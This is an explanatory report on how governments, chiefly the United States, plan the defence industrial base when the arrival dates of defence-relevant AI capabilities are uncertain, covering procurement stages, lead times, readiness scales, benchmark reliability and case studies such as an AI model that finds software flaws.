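# Planning the Defence Industrial Base for Uncertain AI Arrival Dates

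## What the defence industrial base is and how governments plan it

The defence industrial base is the firms, workers, plants, materials and services that develop, make and maintain what armed forces use. It includes the companies that assemble fighter aircraft and submarines, their suppliers, and the mills and chemical works that supply those suppliers. Governments plan it, more or less deliberately, because they are often the only customer for its products, and because a factory has to be paid for in peacetime to be available in the first year of a war.

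AI makes this planning harder. A developer can release a model with a new military use within months, but a factory for equipment that exploits the model or defends against it takes years to build. Planners would therefore like timeline forecasts, which estimate when a given AI capability will arrive, ideally with probabilities. How useful a forecast would be to them depends on how the base is structured and how purchases move through it. The United States publishes more about both than any other country. Its main defence buyer is the Pentagon, or Department of Defense, which the government has also called the Department of War since September 2025.

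### The layers of the base

The prime contractors are at the top. These few large companies sign contracts directly with the government and deliver complete systems. The Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's panel of outside advisers, put the ten biggest contractors' defence awards at roughly $111 billion, about 35 per cent of the Pentagon's budget for procurement and research, in *21st Century Industrial Base for National Defense* (2025, made public in March 2026).

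Lower-tier suppliers sell castings, circuit boards, explosives and software to the primes or to one another. A shortage at the third or fourth tier can stop a prime's assembly line. *Strengthening the United States’ Defense Industrial Base*, a chapter of the White House's 2026 Economic Report of the President, notes that these suppliers tend to get worse payment terms and cash flow than the primes. The suppliers depend in turn on raw materials. Artillery ammunition needs nitrocellulose, and nitrocellulose needs cotton linters, short fibres that the Defense Science Board names as a continuing weak point in ammunition supply.

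The government owns part of the base, which Americans call the Organic Industrial Base. It is a core of public facilities for manufacturing, logistics and surge capacity, which is the ability to raise output quickly above the peacetime rate. Both public and private plants depend on skilled trades. Drawing on a war game by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the Board reports shortages of engineers, electricians, pipefitters, shipfitters and metalworkers, and links them to delays in frigates, submarines and destroyers.

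The boundary of the defence industrial base is partly a matter of choice. The Board uses "defence industrial base" to mean the public and private capacity that can meet the Pentagon's needs in peacetime and in wartime surges. It also proposes a much wider "National Security Industrial Base", which covers the entire productive capacity of the United States and its allies, including civilian industry. The Board says the United States has assembled such a base once, in the Second World War. The distinction matters for AI because most of the firms that AI brings in fall only under the wider definition.

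### What AI adds

The newest candidates for inclusion in the defence industrial base are developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. In *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a CSIS brief, Dahlgren (2024) argued that commercial developers would become a critical part of the base if the Pentagon adopted generative AI widely, and asked what would follow if training a model were a form of defence production. The comparison with weapons rests on cost and complexity, because a large model needs very large datasets, expensive chips, scarce staff and a great deal of electricity. Few firms can afford to build one, and Dahlgren feared that the industry would consolidate as weapons makers did in the 1990s.

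The developers rely on cloud providers, which run the data centres, and the cloud providers rely on chipmakers. Leading models are trained on large clusters of graphics processors. Gaskins's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defense*, an undated roadmap from the Pentagon's industrial base office, describes the chip supply as the fragile part of this chain. Most chips are made in East Asia, where a conflict could cut off the supply entirely, and expanding production is slow and requires heavy capital spending. The roadmap cites a semiconductor-industry forecast that the American share of advanced chip capacity will rise from zero in 2022 to 28 per cent by 2032.

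In 2026 President Trump formally determined that grid infrastructure, including transformers and transmission lines, is essential to national defence, which made it eligible for Defense Production Act funds. According to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), the Energy Department has since offered up to $50 million for transmission capacity in Virginia and West Virginia and up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power stations. Several of the projects are in closely contested electoral districts, and they serve ordinary electricity and gas customers, so they are better evidence of how much the legal category now covers than of any plan for military computing.

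Nearly all these firms sell to civilians first, so defence planners have little control over when they expand. A missile plant exists because the Pentagon ordered missiles, and the Pentagon can more or less set its pace. Model developers and chipmakers expand for commercial reasons and on a commercial schedule, and the Pentagon has to wait its turn with other customers. As Dahlgren points out, the Pentagon's own 2022 strategy accepted the role of "fast-follower" wherever markets drive AI. The Pentagon does save money, because this capacity gets built without a military order.

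### One purchase, from requirement to delivery

Suppose the Army wants a cheap missile to shoot down swarms of AI-piloted drones. Officers first write a requirement, which states what the missile must do, against which targets, and by what year. A forecast could inform this requirement, and would probably have more influence here than at any later stage, because assumptions about enemy drones in 2030 will determine the missile's speed, seeker and price. Mistakes at this stage are expensive because suppliers have to rework designs and manufacturing whenever a requirement changes. The White House cites the Constellation-class frigate as an example of what can happen when a design is unsettled. In 2025, after the first delivery had slipped by three years, the Navy cancelled every ship of the class that builders had not yet started.

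The Pentagon then asks for money, the President sends the request to Congress, and Congress appropriates it, normally for one fiscal year at a time starting on 1 October. A forecast could be used to argue for buying more missiles, or for buying them sooner, but the legislative calendar may override that argument. In September 2026 the President signed a continuing resolution, a stopgap that holds most spending at the previous year's level until 11 December or until a full-year law replaces it. As Smith reported in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026), the Pentagon may not use stopgap money to begin producing anything that had no production funding in fiscal 2026 or earlier, or to raise production rates beyond what fiscal 2026 money can sustain. Because the Army's missile is new, its production would have to wait, however good the forecast. The Senate Appropriations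 Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* records that the US military has already spent one whole fiscal year, 2025, under a stopgap, for the first time in its history.

Once the Army has the money, it can sign a contract. Until then, the manufacturer may have heard a lot about the Army's plans but can't count on any orders. Before investing, it needs a demand signal, which is evidence of future orders firm enough to justify the investment. A forecast is not firm enough. If a company builds a production line because experts expect drone swarms by 2030, it has only one possible customer, which can then press for a lower price or walk away. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and the White House lists it among the reasons firms hesitate to invest in defence work at all. A forecast can still shape the terms of the contract, such as its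 length, the quantities, or who pays for the machinery if the later orders never come.

During production, the prime contractor orders parts, its suppliers order theirs, and all of them look for workers and machines. The lead time is the time from a decision to prepare until usable equipment or capacity exists. It is two or three years for modern munitions and much longer for major weapon programmes. The government, or a supplier willing to take the risk, could act on a forecast by ordering the parts that take longest to arrive ahead of the main order.

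Once the missiles are delivered, units must train with them and maintain them. A forecast made this late helps only with what can still change, which includes the software soldiers can load in the field but not the size of the rocket motor.

### The planner's basic tools

*Multi-year contracts* commit the government to buying the same item over several years, which gives suppliers steadier demand than annual orders. Congress dislikes tying up future budgets and permits these contracts only under specific criteria, although it has widened the Pentagon's authority to use them in recent years. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its spending bill, proposes $40.6 billion for new multi-year contracts covering nine types of munitions, including Patriot interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. The Pentagon cannot start new multi-year contracts under the stopgap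 that now funds it, according to the committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*.

*Stockpiles* are reserves of finished weapons, or the materials to make them, built up before they are needed. Both governments and firms keep them. According to the Defense Science Board, the German arms maker Rheinmetall has increased its reserves of certain materials, including cotton linters and armoured steel, to about three years of production. Western governments let their munitions stocks run low after the Cold War because they expected wars to be short and the weapons were expensive.

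*The Defense Production Act* is the main American statute for steering industry towards defence. Congress passed it in September 1950 to supply the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) sets out its three working parts:

- Title I lets the President require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work.
- Title III provides loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to expand the supply of critical goods.
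- Title VII holds the definitions and some smaller powers, among them voluntary agreements with industry and a reserve of executives whom the government can call into service.

Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Defense Production Act since fiscal 2020, including $10 billion in a single law for the COVID-19 response. The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027 alone is about $30.4 billion, more than twice that total. Oddly for a tool of this size, most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) shows that they lapsed on 30 September 2025 and that Congress revived them only that November. Two further extensions have carried them to 11 December 2026. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill to renew the act until 2031, but by mid-August the Senate had no companion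 bill.

*Mobilisation planning* prepares the conversion of civilian industry to war production. The US War Department began its plan in 1930, a decade before the country needed it. The powers in the Defense Production Act closely resemble those the department's planners proposed. The Defense Science Board finds that the planning function has since largely vanished from the federal government. It recommends a new mobilisation office, a full exercise every year, and a plan that is "threat based, not time-phased", meaning that it depends on what adversaries do rather than on a calendar.

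Other governments use similar tools to different degrees. NATO members pledged in July 2024 to draw up and share national plans for industrial capacity, and the European Union wants its members to buy at least 40 per cent of their defence equipment jointly by 2030. China relies on what it calls military-civil fusion, under which its largest industrial groups make both civilian and military goods, which makes it easier to move new technology between the two.

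### The condition of the American base

At a 1993 dinner now known in the industry as the "Last Supper", the deputy secretary of defence told the heads of the big defence firms that he expected half of them to be gone within five years. Recent assessments by the White House and the Defense Science Board both start from this dinner. By the White House's count, the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors then fell from more than 50 to 5 by the early 2000s, while the Defense Science Board counts a fall from a little over 30 to 5. Competition suffered, and the Pentagon now awards only about half of its contract dollars through competitive bids.

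The surviving firms also became more separate from the rest of the economy. Before 1993, commercial firms that served both markets received about two-thirds of Pentagon spending on major weapon systems, and pure defence specialists received about 5 per cent. Specialists now receive 60 per cent, while commercial firms outside aerospace and defence are down to 9 per cent. The Board and the White House both take these figures from the same CSIS chart, so they are not independent sources. This may be the most awkward finding for AI, because the firms with the relevant skills are the kind that left.

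Capacity also shrank. Defence-related employment fell by 2.1 million between 1985 and 2021, and defence and space production has grown only modestly since 1991, while total American industrial output rose 60 per cent. The White House places much of the blame on the government as a buyer. Annual budgets and repeated stopgap funding have made the Pentagon's demand especially hard to predict since 2008, and firms have responded by favouring upgrades to old systems over new designs. As a result, many of today's defence workers have never taken a new technology from conception to full production.

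The Defense Science Board is blunter. It calls the base "perfectly right-sized for peace" and says it is a myth that a dedicated military industry could sustain a long war against an equal. It cites the strain of supplying Ukraine and the CSIS war game, in which American industry could not expand production in time for a conflict with China. A war game is weak evidence, though the experience of supplying Ukraine supports the same conclusion. Some of the Board's numbers should be used with care. It puts China's manufacturing base at more than 2.5 times the size of America's in one place and more than three times in another, and the footnote for its figure of over 40,000 Chinese suppliers to the Pentagon is still a drafting note.

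The White House reports that spending on procurement, research and industrial expansion is more than a third above the level in the fiscal 2025 defence authorisation act, and credits the administration for the increase. The Senate Appropriations Committee, however, judges that military operations in 2026 exposed shallow munitions stocks and persistent limits on industrial capacity. It also objects that recent growth came largely through one-time funding, when manufacturers need increases they can count on every year.

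## What counts as a defence-relevant AI capability, and when it has arrived

Because the defence industrial base takes years to expand, planners have to name the particular AI capabilities they are preparing for and say what would count as the arrival of each. A defence-relevant AI capability is something an AI system can do that changes what armed forces need to buy, build or defend against. This includes some fairly dull software, such as the kind that keeps a cheap drone on course after its pilot loses the radio link, and excludes much impressive AI.

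### Equipment, threat and tool

AI can be part of the equipment that the industrial base has to supply. Autonomous drones are the usual example. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, defines them as unmanned systems that navigate, make decisions on board and carry out complex operations without human control. Hardly any drones in Ukraine meet that definition, but more modest AI has already changed what is worth buying. One Ukrainian firm sells guidance modules for $300 a drone. By a CSIS estimate that Steckler cites, AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, although their precision remains low. At the midpoints of those ranges, a force would need about a fifth as many drones to get the same number to their targets, but it would need many more processors.

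Computing is equipment too, and the Pentagon wants nearly $30 billion to build its own AI infrastructure, according to Ferren and Nguyen in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, a pair of commentaries from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. AI software can also increase the demand for ordinary weapons. An American intelligence official told a reporter that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding a frontier model had raised it to 5,000. Steckler doubts that this has transformed warfare, but the number of targets struck still matters to munitions makers. American forces struck more than 13,000 in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran.

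AI is also a threat to the defence industrial base and its customers, most obviously through automated cyberattack. A small supplier three tiers below a prime contractor runs much the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else, so a model that finds flaws in that software endangers the supplier whether or not any armed force has adopted AI.

Finally, AI is a tool that can speed up research and production. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, estimate this effect by calculating how long older methods would have taken to match AI's results. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. At that pace, they estimate, the field would have matched the AI system AlphaFold only in the 2070s. One AI weather model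 runs 45,000 times faster than conventional simulation, a gain they estimate faster hardware alone would have delivered around 2045. These are simple extrapolations from chosen successes, and a faster simulation does not by itself speed up a foundry. Their broader argument is stronger. Defence planning has relied on a country's own weapons programmes advancing in step with the science available to its enemies, and they expect AI to make the two advance at different speeds.

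A single AI capability can matter as a threat, as a tool and as part of the equipment being bought. Skill with code, for example, helps an intruder break into a shipyard's network, helps the shipyard's own engineers, and can be built into the vessels they make. Planners need a different date for each use. For a threat, they need the earliest date on which an enemy could use the capability. For a tool, they need the date when engineers in the industrial base adopt it, because it cannot shorten lead times before then. For equipment, they need the date when a dependable version will exist.

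### The stages of arrival

Arrival is the date a capability reaches a stated stage. In a *laboratory demonstration*, a developer or research team makes the capability work under conditions it controls. *Public release* lets outsiders buy, download or otherwise use it. A *qualified military system* has passed the military's tests for a particular use. *Fielding* gives the system to trained units, and *use at scale* begins when so many units rely on it that the force changes how it fights or what it buys.

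Years can separate these stages. The US Navy ordered an unmanned helicopter, the MQ-8C Fire Scout, in 2012, and it flew in 2013, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. After limited fielding, the Navy decided in 2024 to get rid of it, so the Fire Scout reached at most four of the five stages. LUCAS, a low-cost attack drone, went from contract to combat in less than a year, but its maker had copied an Iranian design that Iran had already demonstrated.

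Qualification takes time partly because American law requires field tests "under realistic combat conditions". According to Steckler, the Pentagon issued orders in May 2025 to cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74 per cent and the office's budget by 80 per cent. As a result, future systems may qualify sooner and on less evidence.

### RAND's three stages and the Pentagon's nine levels

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, divide arrival into three stages. Their subject is AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, but the stages suit narrower capabilities too:

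- Capability existence is the first time a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it.
- Operational deployment is the point at which the capability becomes part of widely used products or workflows.
- Societal transformation begins when the capability measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale.

A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. The gaps between stages are hard to predict from history. American manufacturing took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show sector-wide productivity gains. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, though that is evidence of deployment rather than productivity.

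The Pentagon uses technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale that NASA devised in the 1970s. In the National Academies' *Table of Technology Readiness Levels*, researchers observe basic principles at level 1, formulate a concept or application at level 2, and prove the critical function at level 3. *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, from NASA's Earth Science Technology Office, distinguishes the later levels mainly by environment. At level 4 components work in a laboratory, and at level 5 they work in a "relevant" environment, one that resembles real conditions. A prototype works in a relevant environment at level 6 and in an operational one at level 7. At level 8 the completed system has passed its tests, and at level 9 it has succeeded on real missions.

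The two scales line up only roughly with the five stages of arrival:

| Stage of arrival | Nearest readiness level | Nearest RAND stage |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | 4 to 6 | Capability existence |
| Public release | None | Start of operational deployment |
| Qualified military system | 8 | None |
| Fielding | 9, after successful missions | Operational deployment |
| Use at scale | None | Operational deployment or societal transformation |

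Readiness levels are hard to apply to AI models because a level describes a technology in its intended environment, and a frontier model may have thousands of these where a missile has one. GAO's *Appendix VIII*, from the audit office that serves Congress, defines level 9 as successful operation in the intended environment, so the same model could be at level 9 as an office assistant and at level 5 as the pilot of a drone. A rating also may not last, because the behaviour of frontier systems changes with every update, as Ferren and Nguyen point out. They add that a model that looks unremarkable in isolated tests can become a potent cyber weapon once someone connects it to an automated pipeline.

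The ease of copying AI models is another difficulty. After a missile reaches level 9, somebody still has to manufacture it in quantity, but a developer can offer a finished model to millions of people through the cloud at once. The nine levels do not include public release, which may be the most important date for a threat because an attacker does not need a military certificate. RAND's scheme has a different weakness, because a secret cyber weapon that one intelligence agency uses once can affect national security without ever being in wide use. Sarma and colleagues allow for this by advising governments to base safety and security measures on whether a capability exists, and labour and education policy on its later economic effects.

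Officials have added scales to cover what the nine levels leave out. The *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026) from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, covers whether industry can make a product at the relevant cost and scale, whether buyers have committed to it, and whether troops are willing and able to adopt it. It still lists its software readiness level as "coming soon". In *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025), the Pentagon's research and engineering office announced the department's first scale for whether a technology is ready for its human users.

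### Why a benchmark score is not arrival

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A high score is evidence only of a laboratory demonstration, partly because it usually averages one attempt at each task. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much that average can hide. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, in 136 families of four close variants. Eighteen models answered each question six times.

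The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four variants of a question correctly on four tries each, or sixteen correct answers out of sixteen. On that measure the same five models averaged 86 per cent. If a model gets *c* of its six answers to a variant right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is C(*c*,4)/C(6,4), where C(*n*,4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *n*. The score for the family of four variants is the product of their four chances. A model that answers three variants correctly all six times and the fourth five times out of six scores 5/15, or one-third.

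If mistakes fell at random, a model with 97 per cent accuracy would get all sixteen answers right only about 61 per cent of the time. The best models do better because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes. Intermittent faults should worry a weapons tester more, because a system with them can pass its trial and then fail in use.

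Errors in visual perception made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning did little to correct them. It raised one Google model's consistency from 55 to 98 per cent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67 to 70 per cent on visual ones. These results are discouraging for the use of general-purpose models to interpret reconnaissance pictures.

The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. People working alone and without tools answered about 91 per cent of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested whether they could do so sixteen times in a row.

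How much consistency a planner should demand from a model depends on its use. An attacker searching a copy of a program for flaws can try thousands of times and needs to succeed only once. The exam's most lenient measure, at least one correct answer in sixteen, is the better guide to that threat, and the top twelve models scored 99 to 100 per cent on it. A drone that flies near friendly troops has to be right every time. The same model can therefore pose a threat well before it is dependable enough to use in equipment.

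### A model that finds software flaws before its release

Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model from the American developer Anthropic, has more than one possible arrival date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and Anthropic decided against a general release. On 7 April, the company announced the model and gave roughly 50 partners access for defensive work.

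Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

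A week later, Anthropic released a newer model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and to vetted partners as Claude Mythos 5. The underlying model is the same, but the public did not get its full ability to attack software, because safeguards in Fable 5 detect cybersecurity work and pass it to a weaker model (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026).

A planner who protects suppliers needs the date of the laboratory demonstration, because the flaws were already in the suppliers' software and, once one developer could find them, others were likely to follow. Anthropic expected the ability to spread soon, and Ferren and Nguyen report that researchers have reproduced this kind of flaw-finding with open-weight systems, which anyone can download. The public learned of the model six weeks after staff began using it. A June executive order now asks developers to show such models to the government before trusted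 partners receive them. Even after prompt notice, suppliers still have to install the patches, and Ferren and Nguyen consider patching harder than finding the flaws.

### A drone that works in trials but not under jamming

The Switchblade, an American drone that circles above the battlefield and then dives on its target, performed poorly in Ukraine. Steckler blames limited initial testing, which left the drone unprepared for jamming. Jamming blocks GPS and the drone's link to its pilot. A drone that could navigate and decide for itself would be much less vulnerable, so a trial without jamming doesn't test the main benefit that would justify paying for autonomy.

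Laboratory results especially overstate the performance of small drones. The best object-detection models that fit on portable hardware perform about 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions, and navigation by camera is less reliable in poor visibility. Adding sensors helps, but each one adds weight and uses power. Many Ukrainian units have overcome jamming without AI by connecting the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable.

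Planners should use the date on which the drone qualifies under jamming, and the requirement should state the kind of jamming and the success rate. A good trial on a range without jamming supports level 6 at most. It could justify cheap preparations, such as finding a non-Chinese source of batteries and motors, which piloted drones also need, but not a large order for the autonomous version. Qualification can also go out of date, because the enemy will change its jammers and decoys.

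For an enemy drone, the planner should use the fielding date as the arrival date rather than wait for anything like American qualification. Ukraine has cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that troops stop using whatever fails. An adversary with cheap drones could do the same.

### A capability that a rival keeps secret

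A rival state that used AI to find a new way of breaking codes or detecting submarines would have every reason to keep it secret. Generous and colleagues therefore argue that the absence of public news should reassure nobody. They also argue that an old method of estimating a rival's progress has stopped working. American researchers could once judge what others might manage from what they could manage themselves, because every country depended on the same science and on scarce human experts. Nobody has a theory of what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer might discover. They estimate that generating and testing a thousand new algorithms for factoring large numbers, a problem whose difficulty protects much encryption, costs a few hundred dollars, while one promising idea from a team of human experts might cost a million.

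Outsiders cannot observe when such a demonstration happens, so the planner has to assume a date. A reasonable choice is the earliest date a rival with comparable models and computing power could have obtained the result. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to operate the class until late in the century. If the United States waited for proof that a rival could detect the submarines, it would have little time to change them.

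Planners can also justify almost any expense by assuming a date for AI's arrival. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They proposed that the United States attempt such discoveries itself on a large scale, which would mean more work for laboratories like their own. The proposal is still a sensible way to replace a guess with evidence where a solution is easy to check, as in code-breaking. Physical weapons are easier to observe than algorithms, which a rival can keep inside one building. A fleet of autonomous submarines needs shipyards, suppliers and sea trials, and a planner can watch for those before the fleet enters service.

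## Why planners want advance warning

Even a planner who knows which stage of arrival matters has to explain why it is worth paying to learn the date beforehand. The case has four premises:

1. Industrial capacity takes years to build.
2. An AI capability can become militarily important in less time than that.
3. Notice of the capability lets preparation start earlier.
4. Being late costs more than being early.

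If any of them fails for a particular weapon or component, a forecast of the date is worth little there.

### Industrial capacity takes years to build

Most public figures for munitions come from the Pentagon's budget papers, which project when each year's order will arrive. *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, a CSIS analysis by Cancian and Park, uses them to work out how long the United States would need to replace the missiles it fired in the 2026 war with Iran. It divides the wait into administrative lead time, from the appropriation to a signed contract; production lead time, from the contract to the first delivery; and lot time, from the first delivery to the last. For the 2027 order of JASSMs, long-range cruise missiles launched from aircraft, these are 6, 36 and 11 months. The first missile arrives three and a half years after the appropriation, and the last almost a year later.

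Chip plants can take as long. VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021) averages the construction times of about 635 plants built between 1990 and 2020, excluding the time companies spent on permits. C.C. Wei, chairman of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, gives a longer figure in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC expanding 3nm capacity in Taiwan, U.S., Japan* (2026) because he includes the time until mass production. New weapons take far longer because they must first be designed and tested. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) measures the time from a programme's start to initial operational capability, when some units can use and maintain the system.

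| Item | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk cruise missile | Contract | First delivery | 34 months |
| SM-3 and SM-6 ship-launched interceptors | Appropriation | First delivery | 36–39 months |
| JASSM cruise missile | Start of fiscal year | Last delivery | 53 months |
| Chip plants worldwide, 1990–2020 | Construction | Production | 22 months |
| American chip plants, 2010–2020 | Construction | Production | 30 months |
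| Chip plant, by Wei's estimate | Construction | Mass production | 36–60 months |
| 43 major weapon programmes already in service | Programme start | Initial operational capability | 132 months |
| 17 major weapon programmes not yet in service | Programme start | Initial operational capability (expected) | 149 months |

The missile figures are projections, and they assume a 2027 budget that Congress had not passed when the fiscal year began. They also leave out the time needed to get a new purchase into a budget. *Out of Ammo* (Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues, 2026), a Council on Foreign Relations report on deterring a Chinese attack on Taiwan, estimates that if a purchase waited for the next normal budget cycle, large orders would come in late 2027 or 2028 and deliveries around 2030. It concludes that no reform could produce enough submarines, fighters and advanced missiles within two years.

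A gap in deliveries can be misleading, as it was for THAAD, an interceptor for ballistic missiles. CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*, published in December 2025, found that the United States had received no new THAAD interceptors since July 2023 and expected none until April 2027, a gap of 45 months. The Pentagon had bought the interceptors due in April 2027 with fiscal 2021 money, but the wait of about six years was not all manufacturing time. The production line never stopped, and the manufacturer announced its 900th interceptor in January 2025. American stocks had apparently reached their target, so the output went to foreign buyers such as Saudi Arabia, which had ordered 360. Cancian and Park later found that the gap had closed. Newer budget papers show American deliveries throughout 2026, apparently because the Pentagon had moved its own orders ahead of its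 allies'.

The THAAD episode is also the best argument against the premise. If the Pentagon can bring deliveries forward by reordering the queue, some of the lead time depends on priorities, and a determined government could cut it after an AI capability had arrived. Small past orders also explain some of the lead time. The Pentagon bought an average of 86 Tomahawks a year over the past decade, and the factory now makes fewer than 200 a year, although its owner wants capacity for more than 1,000. By contrast, the Air Force bought nearly 500 JASSMs a year, and its stock will recover from the same war within about a year.

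But changing the queue does not produce more interceptors. The THAAD line makes 96 a year at its current surge rate, and the Army has asked for 857. At that rate the order would take almost nine years, even if no ally received any. At the 400 a year that Lockheed Martin plans, it would take just over two years, but Lockheed needs new buildings and tooling to reach that rate. The premise therefore holds for anything the base does not already make in volume, which probably includes most of the equipment a new AI capability would require.

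Official lead times are also more likely to be too short than too long. GAO found that eight programmes had postponed tests or production decisions in the past year without moving their official date of initial capability by a similar amount. The Columbia-class submarine's official date has slipped six months, but the first boat is at least 18 months behind its contract schedule. *Enhancing Decision Accuracy in DoD Acquisition* (Ellis, 2026), a master's project at the Naval Postgraduate School, compared four well-known programmes with their original schedules. The F-35 fighter was more than five years late, the Littoral Combat Ship about ten, and the carrier *Gerald R. Ford* at least two. The Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, a truck that used mature technology, stayed close to plan.

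Four famous cases cannot give an average overrun. Ellis's remedy is reference class forecasting, which predicts a project's outcome from the record of similar past projects instead of from its own plan. Ellis cites a finding that British budget overruns fell from 38 to 5 per cent after the government required the method, though the finding doesn't cover delays. Ellis also simulates forecasts for the four American programmes as illustrations, using AI to pick the comparable projects. These forecasts look accurate, but they don't test the method because Ellis produced them long after the outcomes were known.

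### AI capabilities can become important sooner

In cybersecurity, planners have already faced a case without advance warning, because a defence was needed as soon as the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview were demonstrated.

Physical weapons are a harder case. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, uses submarine detection as its example. The United States relies on submarines for part of its nuclear deterrent because they are hard to find, and it plans to build twelve of the Columbia class. Pruet also co-wrote the Los Alamos paper on AI and scientific surprise, so the two papers should not count as independent support.

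Suppose that by 2030 AI has made undersea sensing progress ten times as fast. Each calendar year then brings ten years' progress at the old rate. In year *t*, the science has reached the point that people would otherwise have expected in year

2030 + 10 × (*t* − 2030).

A century of progress in the decade to 2040 would bring science to the level otherwise expected in 2130. The last Columbia-class submarine would not have made its first deployment by then. Pruet and colleagues estimate that sensing would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of the class's life, which implies that the class would retire around 2080. At the same rate, the science of 2080 would arrive in 2035.

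The tenfold rate is an assumption. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, whose goal of fitting 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25 happens to imply the same rate. They also quote the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science if it made flawed theories predict well enough for researchers to keep using them. Pruet and colleagues think the case for acceleration is getting stronger but admit that very few measurements exist. A much smaller gain would still matter to a ship that serves for decades. If the rate of progress doubled from 2030, the science otherwise expected in 2080 would arrive in 2055, when much of the class would still be in service.

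Finding a submarine takes manufacturing and testing as well as science. One possible sensor detects the slight magnetic disturbance from a metal hull using a superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance. A superconductor that worked at higher temperatures would be easier to use at sea, and researchers are using AI to look for one, so far without a confirmed breakthrough. AI could speed up that search, as well as the design of the sensor and of the software that separates a hull from background noise. Somebody would still have to manufacture the material, install sensors across large areas of ocean, and test them against real submarines in different waters, and even with very good AI, a trial that has to cover all four seasons takes a year.

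These slow steps limit the overall gain. If a share *p* of the old development time goes ten times faster and the rest does not change, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/10).

A century of scientific progress by 2040 would not produce a century's worth of new weapons, because weapons must also be tested, manufactured and installed. As an illustration, a sensor might once have needed ten years of research and ten years of trials, manufacture and installation. If research took one year instead and the other stages took as long as before, the project would take eleven years instead of twenty, making it 1.8 times as fast. Even if research had taken nine-tenths of the original time, the same tenfold speed-up in research would make the project only about five times as fast.

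Still, eleven years is uncomfortable because major American weapon programmes take that long on average to enter service, according to GAO. A navy that began its countermeasure on the day its rival began the sensor would finish at about the same time, and any delay in noticing the rival's work would put it behind by that much.

The main objection to this premise is that armed forces absorb new technology slowly. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mostly on assimilation. If so, planners may have years to prepare between a demonstration and any military effect. This argument works well for equipment that the Pentagon wants for itself but poorly for threats, because the Pentagon's slowness does not delay an enemy. The premise is therefore safest for cyberattack, plausible for cheap drones, and unproven for anything that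 needs years of trials at sea.

### Notice lets preparation start earlier

The evidence that advance warning helps is mixed. Focus Taiwan reported in January 2026 that TSMC had moved mass production at its second Arizona plant from 2028 to the second half of 2027 after American customers urged it to hurry. Early notice of demand worked in that case, but it came from customers with money to spend.

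Encryption is a less encouraging case. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm with which a sufficiently large quantum computer could break much of the encryption in common use. The American standards agency NIST did not announce a competition for replacements until 2015, 21 years later. Pruet and colleagues use this history to show the value of lead time, since organisations would have needed many years to change their systems even if good replacements had appeared quickly.

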